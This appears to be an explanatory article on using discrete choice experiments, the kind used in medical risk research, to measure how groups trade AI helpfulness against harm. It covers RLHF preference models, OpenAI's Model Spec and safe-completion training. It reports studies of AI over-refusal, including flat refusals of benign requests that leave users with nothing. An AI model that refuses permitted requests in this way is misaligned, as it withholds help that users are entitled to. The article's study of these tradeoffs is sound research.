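# Measuring how different groups of people weigh helpfulness against harm in AI behavior

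## What is being traded when an AI system helps or refuses?

Hundreds of millions of people ask AI systems such as ChatGPT to answer questions and do tasks. Fully meeting some of those requests would hurt the user or someone else, so developers train their systems to refuse some requests and answer others only in part. People disagree about how strict a system should be. Economists and medical researchers have long measured such disagreements with discrete choice experiments, surveys in which people repeatedly choose between options whose features the researchers vary. The same method could measure how much usefulness different groups of people would give up for less harm from AI.

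Helpfulness here means how fully and how well a response does what the user asked for. Harm means damage to the user or other people that a response causes or makes more likely.

### One request, three responses

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), a paper from OpenAI, discusses a user who wants to set off a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 meters away. The user asks for the firing current, the length of the leads, the resistance of the circuit and the chance of a misfire. Fireworks commonly contain this kind of material, and the wording doesn't suggest a plan to hurt anyone. OpenAI's model o3 answered in full, with a list of components. Its successor GPT-5 withheld the figures, referred the user to fire-safety standards and the manufacturer's data sheets, and offered a circuit template without numbers. A third possible response is a flat refusal,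 which o3 gave when the same question was worded slightly more suspiciously.

The full answer is equally useful to a display technician, a physics student and a would-be bomber. Whoever asked gets the benefit, while much of the risk falls on bystanders, although an amateur could also injure himself. With the partial answer, the technician has to check a data sheet that he should probably be reading anyway. The student loses rather more, and the bomber gets little that he can use directly. A refusal may protect bystanders slightly better, but it leaves the honest user with nothing, not even safety advice, and a hobbyist who goes ahead regardless could end up in more danger than if he had received the partial answer. The developer also has something at stake. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, lists protecting the company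 from legal and reputational harm as a goal alongside empowering users and preventing serious harm (OpenAI, 2025).

The system usually cannot tell these users apart. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a set of test prompts, illustrates the difficulty by writing roughly the same task in benign, ambiguous and malicious versions. Any response to the ambiguous version is in effect a policy toward everyone who might send it. The expected harm of that policy depends on how many senders mean harm, how much the answer would help them, and how bad the result would be, all of which are hard to estimate.

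Suppose, though, that everybody agreed on the estimates. They could still disagree about the response. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Response | Helpfulness | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 4 | 2 |
| Partial answer | 3 | 0.5 |
| Refusal | 1 | 0 |

If a person values each response at its helpfulness minus *k* times its harm, the full answer is worth 4 − 2*k*, the partial answer 3 − 0.5*k*, and the refusal 1. Someone whose *k* is below two-thirds prefers the full answer, someone whose *k* is between two-thirds and 4 prefers the partial answer, and someone whose *k* is above 4 prefers the refusal. The number *k* is the person's exchange rate, meaning how much helpfulness the person would give up to avoid one unit of harm. More generally, the exchange rate is the person's harm weight divided by their helpfulness weight. The harm weight is how much one added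 unit of harm lowers the person's valuation of the system's behavior, and the helpfulness weight is how much one added unit of helpfulness raises it. Economists call this ratio the marginal rate of substitution.

### Cases where nothing has to be given up

Many bad responses involve no trade between helpfulness and harm. An assistant that deletes every file when the user says "clean up my desktop" has misread the task, and one that gives the wrong dose of a medicine has made a mistake. OpenAI lists both kinds of failure separately from harmful instructions, which it says involve "a direct conflict between empowering the user and preventing harm." Correcting the dose makes the response both more helpful and less harmful, so it is an improvement however someone weighs the two.

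Better training can also improve both helpfulness and safety. Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of one model that differed only in their safety training. One was trained to choose between complying and refusing, while the other was rewarded for "safe-completions," responses that help as far as the safety policy allows. Outside reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy judged pairs of responses to prompts about illicit behavior. They rated 90% of the safe-completion responses safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found the safe-completion response more helpful in 53% of pairs and the other response more helpful in 30%, and the rest were ties. The comparison of GPT-5 with o3 came out the same way, although those two models differ in much besides safety training.

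Some of the reported gain depends on what counts as help. The paper's automated grading gives a flat refusal the lowest helpfulness score, 1 out of 4, and a response that offers only safety education a 2, even though neither gives users any of what they asked for. This difference probably explains part of the largest improvement, more than a full point, which came on malicious prompts. The human reviewers did not use that scale, so their judgments are better evidence that helpfulness and safety can improve together.

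The reviewers also picked the response that better balanced being helpful and avoiding harm, and they mostly chose the safe-completion model. A response that is both safer and more helpful wins at any exchange rate between the two, so only a choice between a more helpful response and a less harmful one helps measure the size of *k*. Some of the pairs were presumably of that kind, but the published win rates average over all of them. Even with the improved method, a model still has to withhold some help, as GPT-5 did when it left out the firing current it could have supplied.

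### How human comparisons set the balance

In an early statement of the AI company Anthropic's goals, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) described an assistant aligned with human values as one that is "helpful, honest, and harmless." That definition leaves open how much of one quality to give up for another. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) used separate sets of data for helpfulness and harmlessness. For the first set, paid workers asked an AI system for help and marked the more helpful of two responses. For the second, they tried to provoke bad behavior and marked the more harmful response. Neither task required workers to weigh help against harm. The balance between the two depended partly on the proportions in which the researchers mixed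 the sets.

The training method in that paper's title, usually shortened to RLHF, became the main way in which large developers shape their systems. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, describe it in three steps:

1. People see two responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer.
2. The developer fits a preference model, also called a reward model, to these choices. It is typically a neural network that gives any response a single score.
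3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the AI system until it tends to produce responses that score highly.

In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert notes that workers on early versions of Anthropic's Claude marked their preference between two responses on an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. Almost every developer reduces such ratings to one chosen and one rejected response. Developers also agree on detailed instructions with the companies that supply the workers, and the public rarely sees these instructions.

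The second step usually relies on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If response A has the score r(A) and response B the score r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give even odds. With a lead of one point, A wins about 73% of the time, and with a lead of two points, about 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the choices people made as probable as possible. Only the gaps between scores matter, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the predicted odds.

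Helpfulness and harm enter this formula only through their effect on the choices. Lambert points out that the score also reflects honesty, tone, length and taste, as well as the workers' culture and the design of the interface they use. Suppose the scores are roughly *a* times helpfulness minus *b* times harm. Then *b*/*a* is an exchange rate between the two, and the preference model has one even if nobody has calculated it. With the invented numbers above and *a* set to 1, the full answer scores highest when *b* is 0.5, the partial answer when *b* is 1, and the refusal when *b* is 5. Reinforcement learning will push the system toward whichever response scores highest. A real preference model is more complicated, and its exchange rate may well differ between, say, medical questions and questions about explosives.

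Designers sometimes build the trade between helpfulness and safety into the reward. Yuan and colleagues score each response for helpfulness, *h*, and for compliance with the safety policy, *s*, both between 0 and 1, and multiply the two. A small drop in *s* then leaves the reward unchanged only if *h* rises by *h*/*s* times as much. That ratio is 1 when the two scores are equal and 3 when *h* is 0.9 and *s* is 0.3. They multiply the scores so that only a response that is both helpful and safe earns a high reward. Multiplying *h* by *s* squared would serve that purpose equally well, but the two formulas can rank responses differently. Under the plain product, a full answer with *h* = 1 and *s* = 0.7 scores 0.7, while a partial answer with *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1 scores 0.6. With *s* squared, the full answer drops to 0.49 and ranks below the partial answer, which still scores 0.6.

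### How written rules set the balance

The score *s* in that reward comes from a written policy, as do many decisions about what a system may do. The Model Spec is OpenAI's most detailed public example of such a policy. In the October 2025 edition, instructions have levels of authority. No developer or user can override the rules at the top level, such as the ban on helping anyone build biological weapons. Developers or users can change the defaults, which rank below those rules.

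A rule of the first kind has no ordinary exchange rate between helpfulness and harm, because no amount of helpfulness justifies an exception. Such a rule can also serve a purpose other than preventing damage. In one of the Spec's examples, a user who wants to build a spherical bomb asks for the volume of a sphere one meter in radius. The model should refuse, even though the formula is in school textbooks. OpenAI's reason is that helping someone who has announced an illicit purpose would amount to endorsing it. If the purpose is unclear and no other rule forbids an answer, the model should typically assume good intentions and comply. The rules therefore settle the clear cases by the user's stated intent. In the fireworks case, much depends on how the more detailed policies treat the information itself.

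OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that being "helpful and safe" is value-laden and that "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make." On this view, people still need to decide the balance for a more capable model. Seven months later, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganization around five values: staying faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and open, supporting people's agency, and acting with care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimizing harm covers both firm safety boundaries and the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Those consequences have to be weighed, and a list of values does not supply the weights. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that the five values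 frequently conflict. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in difficult cases, where knowing how much weight to give each value would matter most.

OpenAI is asking the public where they disagree with the balance in its new Spec, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). Such comments can reveal that somebody objects, but they are a poor guide to how many people share the objection or how much helpfulness they would give up to have it met.

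OpenAI also says that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Lambert argues that outsiders cannot check whether a trained model reflects the instructions its human raters received. OpenAI has since released test scenarios for compliance with the Spec, which partly addresses the problem. The tests compare a model's behavior with the company's text, which could still differ greatly from what most users or most bystanders would choose.

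### Two questions about groups

One question is how much helpfulness different groups of people would give up to reduce harm. Another is whether a preference model trained on everyone's comparisons together reflects the differences between groups. This second question arises because standard RLHF assumes that everyone's choices come from one true reward function, plus noise. Conitzer and colleagues write that fitting one model to choices from people with different values amounts to a "rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation."

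A "group" can be defined by country, age or politics, which surveys routinely record and developers can sometimes act on. OpenAI, for example, already applies extra safeguards for users under 18. Experience of harm may matter as much. A person who has lost savings to a fraudster, or a relative to suicide, might weigh some harms much more heavily than a neighbor of the same age and party. Researchers can also find groups in the data by clustering people who make similar choices, even if they share no visible trait. Two countries could have the same average exchange rate even though each contains one cluster that would accept almost any risk for a full answer and another that would accept almost none.

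It also matters whether the group is the people who supply the comparisons, the people who use the system, or everyone it affects. Conitzer and colleagues start from everyone affected, and note that developers have mostly recruited raters through crowdwork platforms and contractors. In the fireworks case, the people with the most to lose from a full answer are those standing near the charge, who may not be users.

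## How does a choice experiment turn choices into weights?

A discrete choice experiment asks people to choose between hypothetical AI assistants that differ in helpfulness and harm. For example, Assistant X might fully answer 90 of every 100 requests and contribute to 5 serious harms per 10,000 requests, while Assistant Y fully answers 70 of every 100 and contributes to 2 serious harms per 10,000. Someone who picks Y gives up some helpfulness to avoid some harm. One choice doesn't show how much more helpfulness the person would have given up, and the person may have misread the numbers, so the experiment asks many people about many pairs and changes the numbers from one pair to the next.

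The features that vary, here answered requests and serious harms, are called attributes, and the values an attribute can take, such as 90 and 70, are its levels. *Designing Language Technologies for Social Good* (Mukhija, Choudhury and Bali, 2021) traces the underlying idea to the economist Kelvin Lancaster's 1966 theory that people value a product by valuing each of its attributes. Six attributes with four levels each make 4,096 possible products, far too many to show anyone. Researchers therefore pick a subset in which the attributes vary almost independently, as *From Prompts to Preferences* (Brauner, 2026) explains. If every 20 extra answered requests came with exactly 3 extra harms, researchers couldn't tell which difference people were responding to.

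### Utility, noise and the logit formula

Economists analyze the choices with a random utility model. It assumes that each option has some utility for the person choosing, part of which depends on the attributes:

U = V + noise

V = β₁ × (answered requests per 100) + β₂ × (serious harms per 10,000)

The coefficients β₁ and β₂ are the weights. Normally β₁ is positive and β₂ is negative, and the harm weight is the absolute value of β₂. The noise covers everything else that affects the choice, such as inattention or a guess about which company makes the assistant. The person picks the option with the highest U. Researchers can't observe the noise, so they can predict only how likely each choice is.

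In 1974 the economist Daniel McFadden published the standard formula for that prediction, the logit. If the noise in each option is independent and follows a slightly lopsided bell curve called the Gumbel distribution, the chance that a person chooses option *i* out of *n* is

P(i) = e^V(i) / (e^V(1) + … + e^V(n))

Based on the invented scores for the fireworks request, a person who would give up one unit of helpfulness to avoid one unit of harm would value the full answer at 2, the partial answer at 2.5 and the refusal at 1. The formula gives this person a 33% chance of choosing the full answer, a 55% chance of choosing the partial answer and a 12% chance of choosing the refusal.

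With only two options, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^V(X) leaves

P(X) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V(X) − V(Y)))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula that developers use to fit preference models, with V in place of the score r. A preference model computes r from the whole text of a response, whereas V in a choice experiment is a short sum, so anyone can see the weights.

### Two assistants and two groups

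Suppose an experiment finds that groups A and B both give each answered request a weight of 0.04, but A gives each serious harm a weight of −0.40 and B gives it −0.10. For group A, assistant X is worth 0.04 × 90 − 0.40 × 5 = 1.6, and assistant Y is worth 0.04 × 70 − 0.40 × 2 = 2.0.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight per answered request | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Weight per serious harm | −0.40 | −0.10 |
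| Value of X | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| Value of Y | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Share choosing X | 40% | 62% |
| Exchange rate (answered requests per harm) | 10 | 2.5 |

In group A, one more serious harm per 10,000 requests lowers V by 0.40, and one more full answer per 100 requests raises it by 0.04. The exchange rate is 0.40/0.04, or 10 full answers per 100 requests for each serious harm per 10,000. In group B, it is 2.5. Over 10,000 requests, members of group A would therefore give up 1,000 full answers to avoid one serious harm, and members of group B would give up 250.

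Choosing X over Y brings 2,000 more full answers and 3 more harms per 10,000 requests, or about 667 answers per harm. That is less than group A requires and more than group B requires, so most of A choose Y and most of B choose X. Many people in each group still choose the other assistant. The model treats these choices as noise, although some could reflect real differences within the group, which more elaborate models allow for. Doubling both of a group's weights would make its choices more lopsided without changing its exchange rate, which complicates comparisons between groups.

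### Working back from choices to weights

Researchers start with the choices and have to find the weights. Suppose that 40 out of 100 members of group A choose X over Y. The formula converts that share into a difference in value, ln(40/60) = −0.41. Since X has 20 more answered requests and 3 more harms,

20β₁ + 3β₂ = −0.41

Many combinations of weights satisfy this equation. For example, 0.04 and −0.40 approximately satisfy it, but so do 0.01 and −0.20, which would mean an exchange rate of 20 instead of 10. A second pair of assistants narrows these to one combination. Suppose the same people choose between two assistants that cause the same number of harms but answer 90 and 70 requests, and 69 of them pick the more helpful one. Then 20β₁ = ln(69/31) = 0.80, so β₁ is 0.04 and, from the first equation, β₂ must be about −0.40.

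Real experiments include many more pairs than weights, and no set of weights reproduces every share exactly, so researchers use maximum likelihood, which developers also use to fit preference models. For any candidate weights, they calculate the probability of each observed choice and add up the logarithms of these probabilities. The best estimate is the set of weights with the highest sum. For the 100 choices between X and Y, group A's weights give a sum of −67.3 and group B's weights give −77.4. This gap of 10.1 means that the observed choices are more than 20,000 times as probable under A's weights as under B's.

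The estimates depend partly on who happened to be sampled. If 45 people instead of 40 had chosen X, which could easily happen by chance, the estimated exchange rate would have been 8.3 instead of 10.

### Why importance ratings do not give weights

A simpler survey would ask people to rate how important helpfulness and safety are to them, from 1 to 5. Members of group A and group B could all truthfully answer 5 to both questions, because they can rate one quality highly without lowering their rating of the other. Unequal ratings wouldn't help much either, because they don't refer to particular amounts of harm or help. A 5 for safety and a 4 for helpfulness doesn't mean that avoiding one harm is worth 1.25 answered requests.

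Most users could choose between X and Y, but few could say offhand how many answered requests a serious harm is worth if researchers asked them directly. Economists ask a similarly direct question when they ask people how much they would pay for a single feature. Mukhija and colleagues note that people find such open questions hard when they are not used to paying for the feature. Yes-or-no versions are easier but seem to produce inflated answers, possibly because people tend to say yes.

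Ratings of whole products are more useful than ratings of importance. If people score many assistants with different mixes of helpfulness and harm, researchers can work out weights from how the scores change with the mix. Early studies used such ratings, but according to Brauner, the field moved to choices because they resemble real decisions more closely and fit directly into random utility theory.

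Choice experiments can also produce "importance" scores, which are easy to misunderstand because they depend on the range of levels in the survey. Wilson, Garibaldi and colleagues (2025), in *Preferences for Attachment Devices for Individuals with Lower-Limb Loss*, asked 188 people who had lost part of a leg to choose between hypothetical devices for attaching a prosthesis to the bone. Each person saw 20 pairs of devices, described by eight attributes. The researchers scored an attribute's importance as the gap in utility between its best and worst levels, and the risk of serious infection scored highest. Increasing that risk from 0 to 50%, the full range in the survey, lowered utility by 1.32, but increasing it from 0 to 10%, which is closer to the real figure, lowered utility by only 0.51. Eliminating a 60% chance of daily pain raised utility by 0.87. If the survey had stopped at a 10%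 infection risk, pain relief would have ranked above infection even though people's preferences were the same.

### Maximum acceptable risk

The closest working precedent for measuring how people weigh helpfulness against harm in AI comes from medicine, where choice experiments show which risks patients would take for which benefits. The usual measure is the maximum acceptable risk, the largest increase in the chance of some bad outcome that a given benefit still makes up for. When each added unit of risk lowers utility by the same amount,

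maximum acceptable risk = utility gained from the benefit / utility lost per unit of risk

Group A gains 0.8 in utility from 20 more answered requests and loses 0.40 for each additional serious harm per 10,000, so it would accept at most 2 more serious harms per 10,000 in exchange for those answers. Group B would accept up to 8. Assistant X causes 3 more per 10,000 than assistant Y, which is above group A's limit but within group B's.

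Some studies invert the ratio and report a minimum acceptable benefit. In *Patient preferences for features of HER2-targeted treatment*, Mansfield, Botha and colleagues (2022) surveyed 302 people with advanced breast cancer to find how many extra months without disease progression would make up for particular side effects. The exchange rate between helpfulness and harm is the same kind of measure.

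A study of heart failure shows the whole calculation. Reed, Fairchild and colleagues (2019), in *Patients' Willingness to Accept Mitral Valve Procedure-Associated Risks*, asked what risks patients would accept to have a leaking heart valve repaired through a catheter instead of relying on drugs. The survey described hypothetical devices by the patient's physical functioning, the number of hospital stays over the next two years, and the risks of death and of severe bleeding within 30 days. It rated functioning by New York Heart Association class, from IV, the most severely limited, to I. Respondents were told to assume that if they turned down a device, they would remain in class IV, with five hospital stays and no added risk. Fairchild, Reed and Gonzalez (2022), in *Method for Calculating the Simultaneous Maximum Acceptable Risk Threshold (SMART)*, give the weights from 419 respondents, rescaled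 so that functioning runs from 0 to 10.

| Attribute | Weight at each level |
|---|---|
| Physical functioning | IV: 0; III: 7.75; II: 9.28; I: 10 |
| Hospital stays in two years | 5: 0; 3: 1.12; 2: 0.34 |
| 30-day risk of death | 1%: 0; 2%: −0.36; 4%: −2.61; 7%: −5.35; 10%: −7.29 |
| 30-day risk of severe bleeding | 1%: 0; 2%: 0.49; 4%: −1.12; 7%: −2.80; 10%: −3.61 |
| Having a device | No: 0; yes: 7.28 |

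An improvement from class III to class II is worth 9.28 − 7.75 = 1.53. Raising the risk of death from 1% to 2% offsets 0.36 of this, leaving 1.17. Between 2% and 4%, each percentage point offsets about 1.13, so roughly one more point offsets the rest. The maximum acceptable increase in risk is therefore about 2.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.7). For an improvement from class IV to class III, which is worth five times as much, the maximum is 9.7 points.

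That larger figure takes the risk of death to 10.7%, slightly above the highest level in the survey. The figures for bigger improvements, 12.1 and 13.2 points, go further above it and depend on extending the last segment of the line. Some of the weights are also odd. Respondents seemed to prefer a 2% risk of bleeding to a 1% risk, which may be chance, since the confidence intervals overlap. They also preferred a device that left them with three hospital stays to one that left them with two. This result is hard to explain, and its confidence intervals do not overlap.

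Each maximum acceptable risk also assumes that nothing else gets worse. The improvement from class III to class II would make up for an added 2.0 percentage points of risk of death or an added 3.7 points of risk of bleeding, but not both. Fairchild and colleagues calculate which combinations of the two increases the improvement would make up for. Under their weights, if the risk of bleeding rises from 1% to 4%, only about one added point of risk of death remains acceptable. Similarly, in return for more answered requests, people might accept an AI assistant that was somewhat more likely to help fraudsters, or one that was somewhat more likely to give dangerous medical advice, but reject one with both increases.

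### How the US regulator uses such evidence

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sponsored a choice experiment that surveyed 540 obese adults about weight-loss devices. The agency drew on the results when it reviewed the Maestro Rechargeable System, an implant for treating obesity. The implant's trial had missed its original goal, which was for patients with the implant to lose at least 10% more of their excess weight than the control group. Drug Discovery and Development reported that an advisory panel still judged the benefits greater than the risks for the intended patients, and that the FDA also looked at the survey, in which one group of patients would accept the risks for the expected weight loss. The FDA approved the device. RTI's *Giving Patients a Voice in Regulatory Decisions*, which describes the experiment, says nobody can tell how much weight the FDA gave the survey.

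Under FDA's *Patient Preference Information* (2016), evidence that "a significant number of reasonable and well-informed patients" would accept a device's risks could help support its approval, even if the average patient wouldn't want it. The FDA could also approve a device only for a subgroup. In one hypothetical example, a knee implant helps patients with the worst pain more than others, and a preference study finds that these patients benefit by more than the minimum they require to accept the risk. The FDA might then approve the implant for those patients alone.

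In March 2026, FDA's *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information Over the Total Product Life Cycle* replaced that guidance. Companies still decide whether to submit preference studies, but the FDA now describes uses for them from early device design through enforcement. Hogan Lovells' *A decade later, FDA updates its patient preference information guidance* summarizes two real cases from the document. In one, a study of 142 patients supported allowing people to use a dialysis machine at home without a caregiver present. In the other, parents' preferences determined how much benefit a trial of ear tubes for children had to show. The law firm adds that the agency still has a limited record of relying on such studies. An earlier article, *Integrating the Voice of the Patient Into the Medical Device Regulatory Process*, counted five completed marketing decisions that had included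 them.

The dialysis study used a simpler method than a choice experiment, the threshold technique. Researchers fix the benefit and change one risk until the person changes their choice. In *Acceptable risks of treatments to prevent rheumatoid arthritis among first-degree relatives*, for example, participants imagined that they had a 60% chance of developing the disease and that a treatment would reduce that chance to 20%. The researchers then raised or lowered one side-effect risk while the other two stayed fixed. This method finds each person's limit without a statistical model, but it gives little information about several risks at once.

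For drugs, the FDA has issued a draft of an international guideline, ICH's *E22 General Considerations for Patient Preference Studies*. The final version is expected in 2027, according to ISPOR's *ICH E22*. The draft says that measured risk thresholds can inform the assessment of benefits and risks, alongside the usual evidence on safety and efficacy. Holmes, Plumpton and colleagues (2018), in *Patient‐Focused Drug Development Methods for Benefit–Risk Assessments*, applied weights from choice experiments to clinical trial data on epilepsy drugs, and compared the resulting ranking with the one from the trials alone. A developer could rank AI assistants similarly, by measuring how often each one helps and harms and applying a group's weights to the results.

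The medical precedent fits AI less well when the harm falls on other people. A heart patient who accepts a higher risk of death also gets the better functioning. The ICH draft accordingly warns against substituting the preferences of caregivers or doctors for those of patients. AI can harm people who don't use it, and a survey of users alone would leave them out.

### When a single ratio misleads

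One exchange rate describes a person well only if each added unit of help or harm matters about as much as the one before, and often it doesn't. In *Patient Preferences for Post‐Radical Cystectomy Treatment in Muscle‐Invasive Bladder Cancer*, Japanese patients would accept a 40% risk of serious side effects to have two disease-free years instead of one, but much less risk to have three instead of two. *Quantifying Benefit-Risk Trade-Offs Toward Prophylactic Treatment Among Adult Patients With Hemophilia A* measured how much added risk of developing inhibitors, antibodies that interfere with treatment, patients in China would accept. They would accept 2.3 points to cut their bleeds from 12 a year to 6 and twice that, 4.6 points, to cut them to zero, so a single exchange rate works for bleeds. It doesn't work for doses, because they would accept 1.5 points to go from three doses a week to two,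 but only 2 points to go from three to one.

Assuming that each extra unit of an attribute matters equally can noticeably change the answer. Wilson and colleagues made this assumption when they calculated that people would accept a 33.7% risk of infection in return for eliminating a 60% chance of daily pain. When they estimated each level of risk separately, each of the first 10 percentage points lowered an option's utility by about 0.05, and each of the next 40 by only about 0.02. Joining those estimates with straight lines gives a maximum acceptable risk of around 28%. For AI assistants, 10 more answered requests could easily matter more when the assistant answers 40 out of 100 than when it answers 90. An experiment needs at least three levels of an attribute to detect such a difference, and it can't show what happens beyond the highest level. According to the FDA's new guidance, as quoted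 by Hogan Lovells, extrapolating beyond the tested levels "is generally not considered a valid practice."

Some people set a limit on harm instead of trading it against helpfulness at some rate. For example, a user might reject any assistant that causes more than 3 serious harms per 10,000 requests and choose the most helpful of the rest, even if it causes more harm. No number of answered requests would make up for exceeding the limit, much as under OpenAI's absolute prohibitions. A straight-line model fitted to this user's choices would still produce a moderate exchange rate, and would wrongly predict that the user would choose X if it answered enough additional requests.

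Ratios also become unstable when the denominator is small or uncertain. If a group's harm weight is 0.40 but its helpfulness weight could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.07, its exchange rate could be anywhere from about 6 to 40. The heart study has a similar problem with bleeding risk. The maximum acceptable increase for an improvement from class IV to class III was above 20 points, but the confidence interval ran from zero to more than 20, which is too wide to be much use to a regulator.

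A choice experiment cannot measure an exchange rate for people who refuse to trade at all. Someone who chooses Y over X reveals a rate above 6.7 answered requests per harm, apart from noise. If the same person picks the less harmful assistant in every pair, researchers learn only that the rate is higher than the best offer in the survey, and the estimated harm weight can grow without bound. In a medical study, Wilson and colleagues identified a group, about 17% of their sample, that wanted the benefits of a new device but was unwilling to accept the risks of infection and failure in exchange. Inattention can produce the same pattern because, as Brauner notes, some respondents save effort by looking at only one or two prominent attributes.

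*Quantifying Preferences for CAR‐T Compared to Standard of Care*, a study of patients with the blood cancer multiple myeloma, handled refusals to trade by first sorting respondents by their patterns of choice. One group traded benefits against risks, another mainly minimized the risk of dying from the treatment, and some gave answers too erratic to use. The researchers calculated maximum acceptable risks only for those who traded. If limits on daily activity were minor and there was no risk of hospitalization from severe side effects, these patients would accept up to an 8% risk of death from the treatment in exchange for two more years without relapse. Younger patients with a college degree were more likely to be in this group, while older patients without one were more likely to minimize the risk of death. Averaging all the respondents together would have hidden that difference and suggested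 that many of the older patients tolerated more risk than they did.

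## What would a choice experiment about AI behavior ask?

To measure how people weigh helpfulness against harm, a survey has to show them definite amounts of both. Suppose researchers want to know how freely people think AI assistants should answer questions about medicines and household chemicals. Most people who ask such questions have good reasons, but a full answer occasionally helps someone take a dangerous dose or poison somebody else. The survey could describe each assistant by five attributes:

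| Attribute | Levels |
|---|---|
| Questions it answers in full, out of 100 | 60; 70; 80; 90 |
| People hurt because of an answer, per 10,000 questions | 1; 2; 5; 10 |
| How badly each of them is hurt | Recovers within a week; spends a month in hospital and recovers; is permanently disabled |
| Who is hurt | The person who asked; someone else |
| What it does with the other questions | Says only that it can't help; also explains the danger; explains the danger and gives the safe part of the answer |

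Each card shows two assistants. This one tells respondents to imagine choosing an assistant for their own use, and that the two cost the same and are equally good at everything else:

| | Assistant X | Assistant Y |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in full | 90 out of 100 questions | 70 out of 100 questions |
| People hurt because of an answer | 5 per 10,000 questions | 2 per 10,000 questions |
| How badly | A month in hospital, then recovery | A month in hospital, then recovery |
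| Who is hurt | Someone else | The person who asked |
| Other questions | Says only that it can't help | Explains the danger |

Two questions appear below the table: "Which assistant would you choose?" and "Would you really use it, or would you rather not ask an AI about these subjects?"

### Why these attributes and levels

The amounts of help and harm offered determine which exchange rates the survey can measure. The least generous trade is 10 more full answers per 100 for 9 more injuries per 10,000, or about 1 answer per injury in the units used earlier. The most generous is 30 more answers for 1 more injury. The exchange rates of groups A and B in the earlier example, 10 and 2.5, are within this range. Using four levels of each also lets researchers check whether the fifth injury matters as much as the second. The survey leaves out zero injuries because no developer could promise that,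 and because people may value complete safety far more than a reduction from two injuries to one.

Help and harm vary separately, so some cards show an assistant that refuses many requests and still hurts many people. Such assistants are realistic. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models and found that refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones were largely independent failures.

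Severity needs more care in the analysis than the other attributes. If it had a term of its own, the model would treat permanent disability as equally bad whether it struck one person or ten. A better model multiplies the number of injuries by a weight that depends on the kind of injury:

V = β × (full answers) − h × (people hurt) + r

Here *h* has six values, one for each combination of severity and victim, and *r* depends on how the assistant handles the other questions. Dividing each *h* by β gives six exchange rates. Death is not on the list because many people would probably refuse any trade that involved it, so the results don't cover answers that could kill.

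Neighboring levels of the last attribute differ in only one respect. Comparing the first two gives the value of an explanation, and comparing the second and third gives the value of a partial answer. The partial answer will probably matter. Zheng, Hu and colleagues, in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), had 480 people judge 3,840 pairs of requests and responses, and general information without actionable details came out best. The value of an explanation is less certain. In that paper's regressions, a bare refusal differed more from a full answer than an explained refusal did on all seven measures of how people perceived the response. But *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that explaining refusals did not change people's overall evaluation of an AI system. Both could be true if an explanation softens one refusal without changing what people think of an assistant that keeps refusing.

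The design does not include a price. Zou (2026) included one in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* and could therefore express the value of privacy in dollars. But dollar values can be misleading when comparing groups. Richer people usually mind a given price less, so a rich group could appear to weigh harm more heavily just because its members have more money.

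The subject of the questions also matters. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between AI systems used for medical treatment, bank loans or education. Avoiding harm counted for significantly more in the medical setting than on average across all three, and for less in the other two. Exchange rates between helpfulness and harm for questions about medicines may therefore be a poor guide to those for questions about, say, investments.

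### Descriptions or real responses

Researchers could instead show people actual responses that vary. People would then see what the help consists of, which they can't learn from "90 out of 100 questions". Brauner also warns that tables may lead people to process attributes one at a time instead of judging the profile as a whole, and has built software that turns each profile into a few sentences.

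Real responses don't come with a rate of harm, so readers have to guess how likely a response is to hurt somebody, and how badly. Two readers who give harm the same weight may choose differently because they guessed differently. Real responses also vary in ways unrelated to harm. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) broke down clinicians' preferences between medical responses and found that length, clarity and completeness together explained slightly more than accuracy and harmlessness did. Whether the response refused or referred the patient elsewhere explained almost nothing.

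Caution in a text is also hard for researchers to identify. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what people said they valued in AI with the responses they rewarded. People who put more weight on safety seemed to reward refusals and disclaimers somewhat more, but the association was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Stated priorities may have little effect on what people like, or readers may not think a disclaimer makes a response safer.

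Descriptions are better for measuring an exchange rate between help and harm, because researchers know exactly how much of each an option contains. Before the first card, the survey could show a question about medicines with a full answer, a partial answer and a refusal, so that respondents know what these terms mean. Choices between descriptions are still hypothetical, and people might choose differently when using an AI.

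### One response or a policy, a user or a citizen

The card describes what an assistant does over thousands of questions. A survey about a single response would be easier to answer, but people might picture one honest person asking and approve a full answer that they wouldn't want everyone to get.

The number of user questions a scenario covers can affect choices even when the ratio of extra injuries to extra full answers stays the same. Assistant X hurts 3 more people than Y over 10,000 questions and 300 more over a million, while the number of extra full answers grows in proportion. A respondent who accepts three more injuries in exchange for a more useful service might reject 300. But for someone who asks 20 such questions a year, the chance that one of them leads to an injury that year is 1% with X and 0.4% with Y. Researchers could measure the effect of scale by showing different respondents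 different totals.

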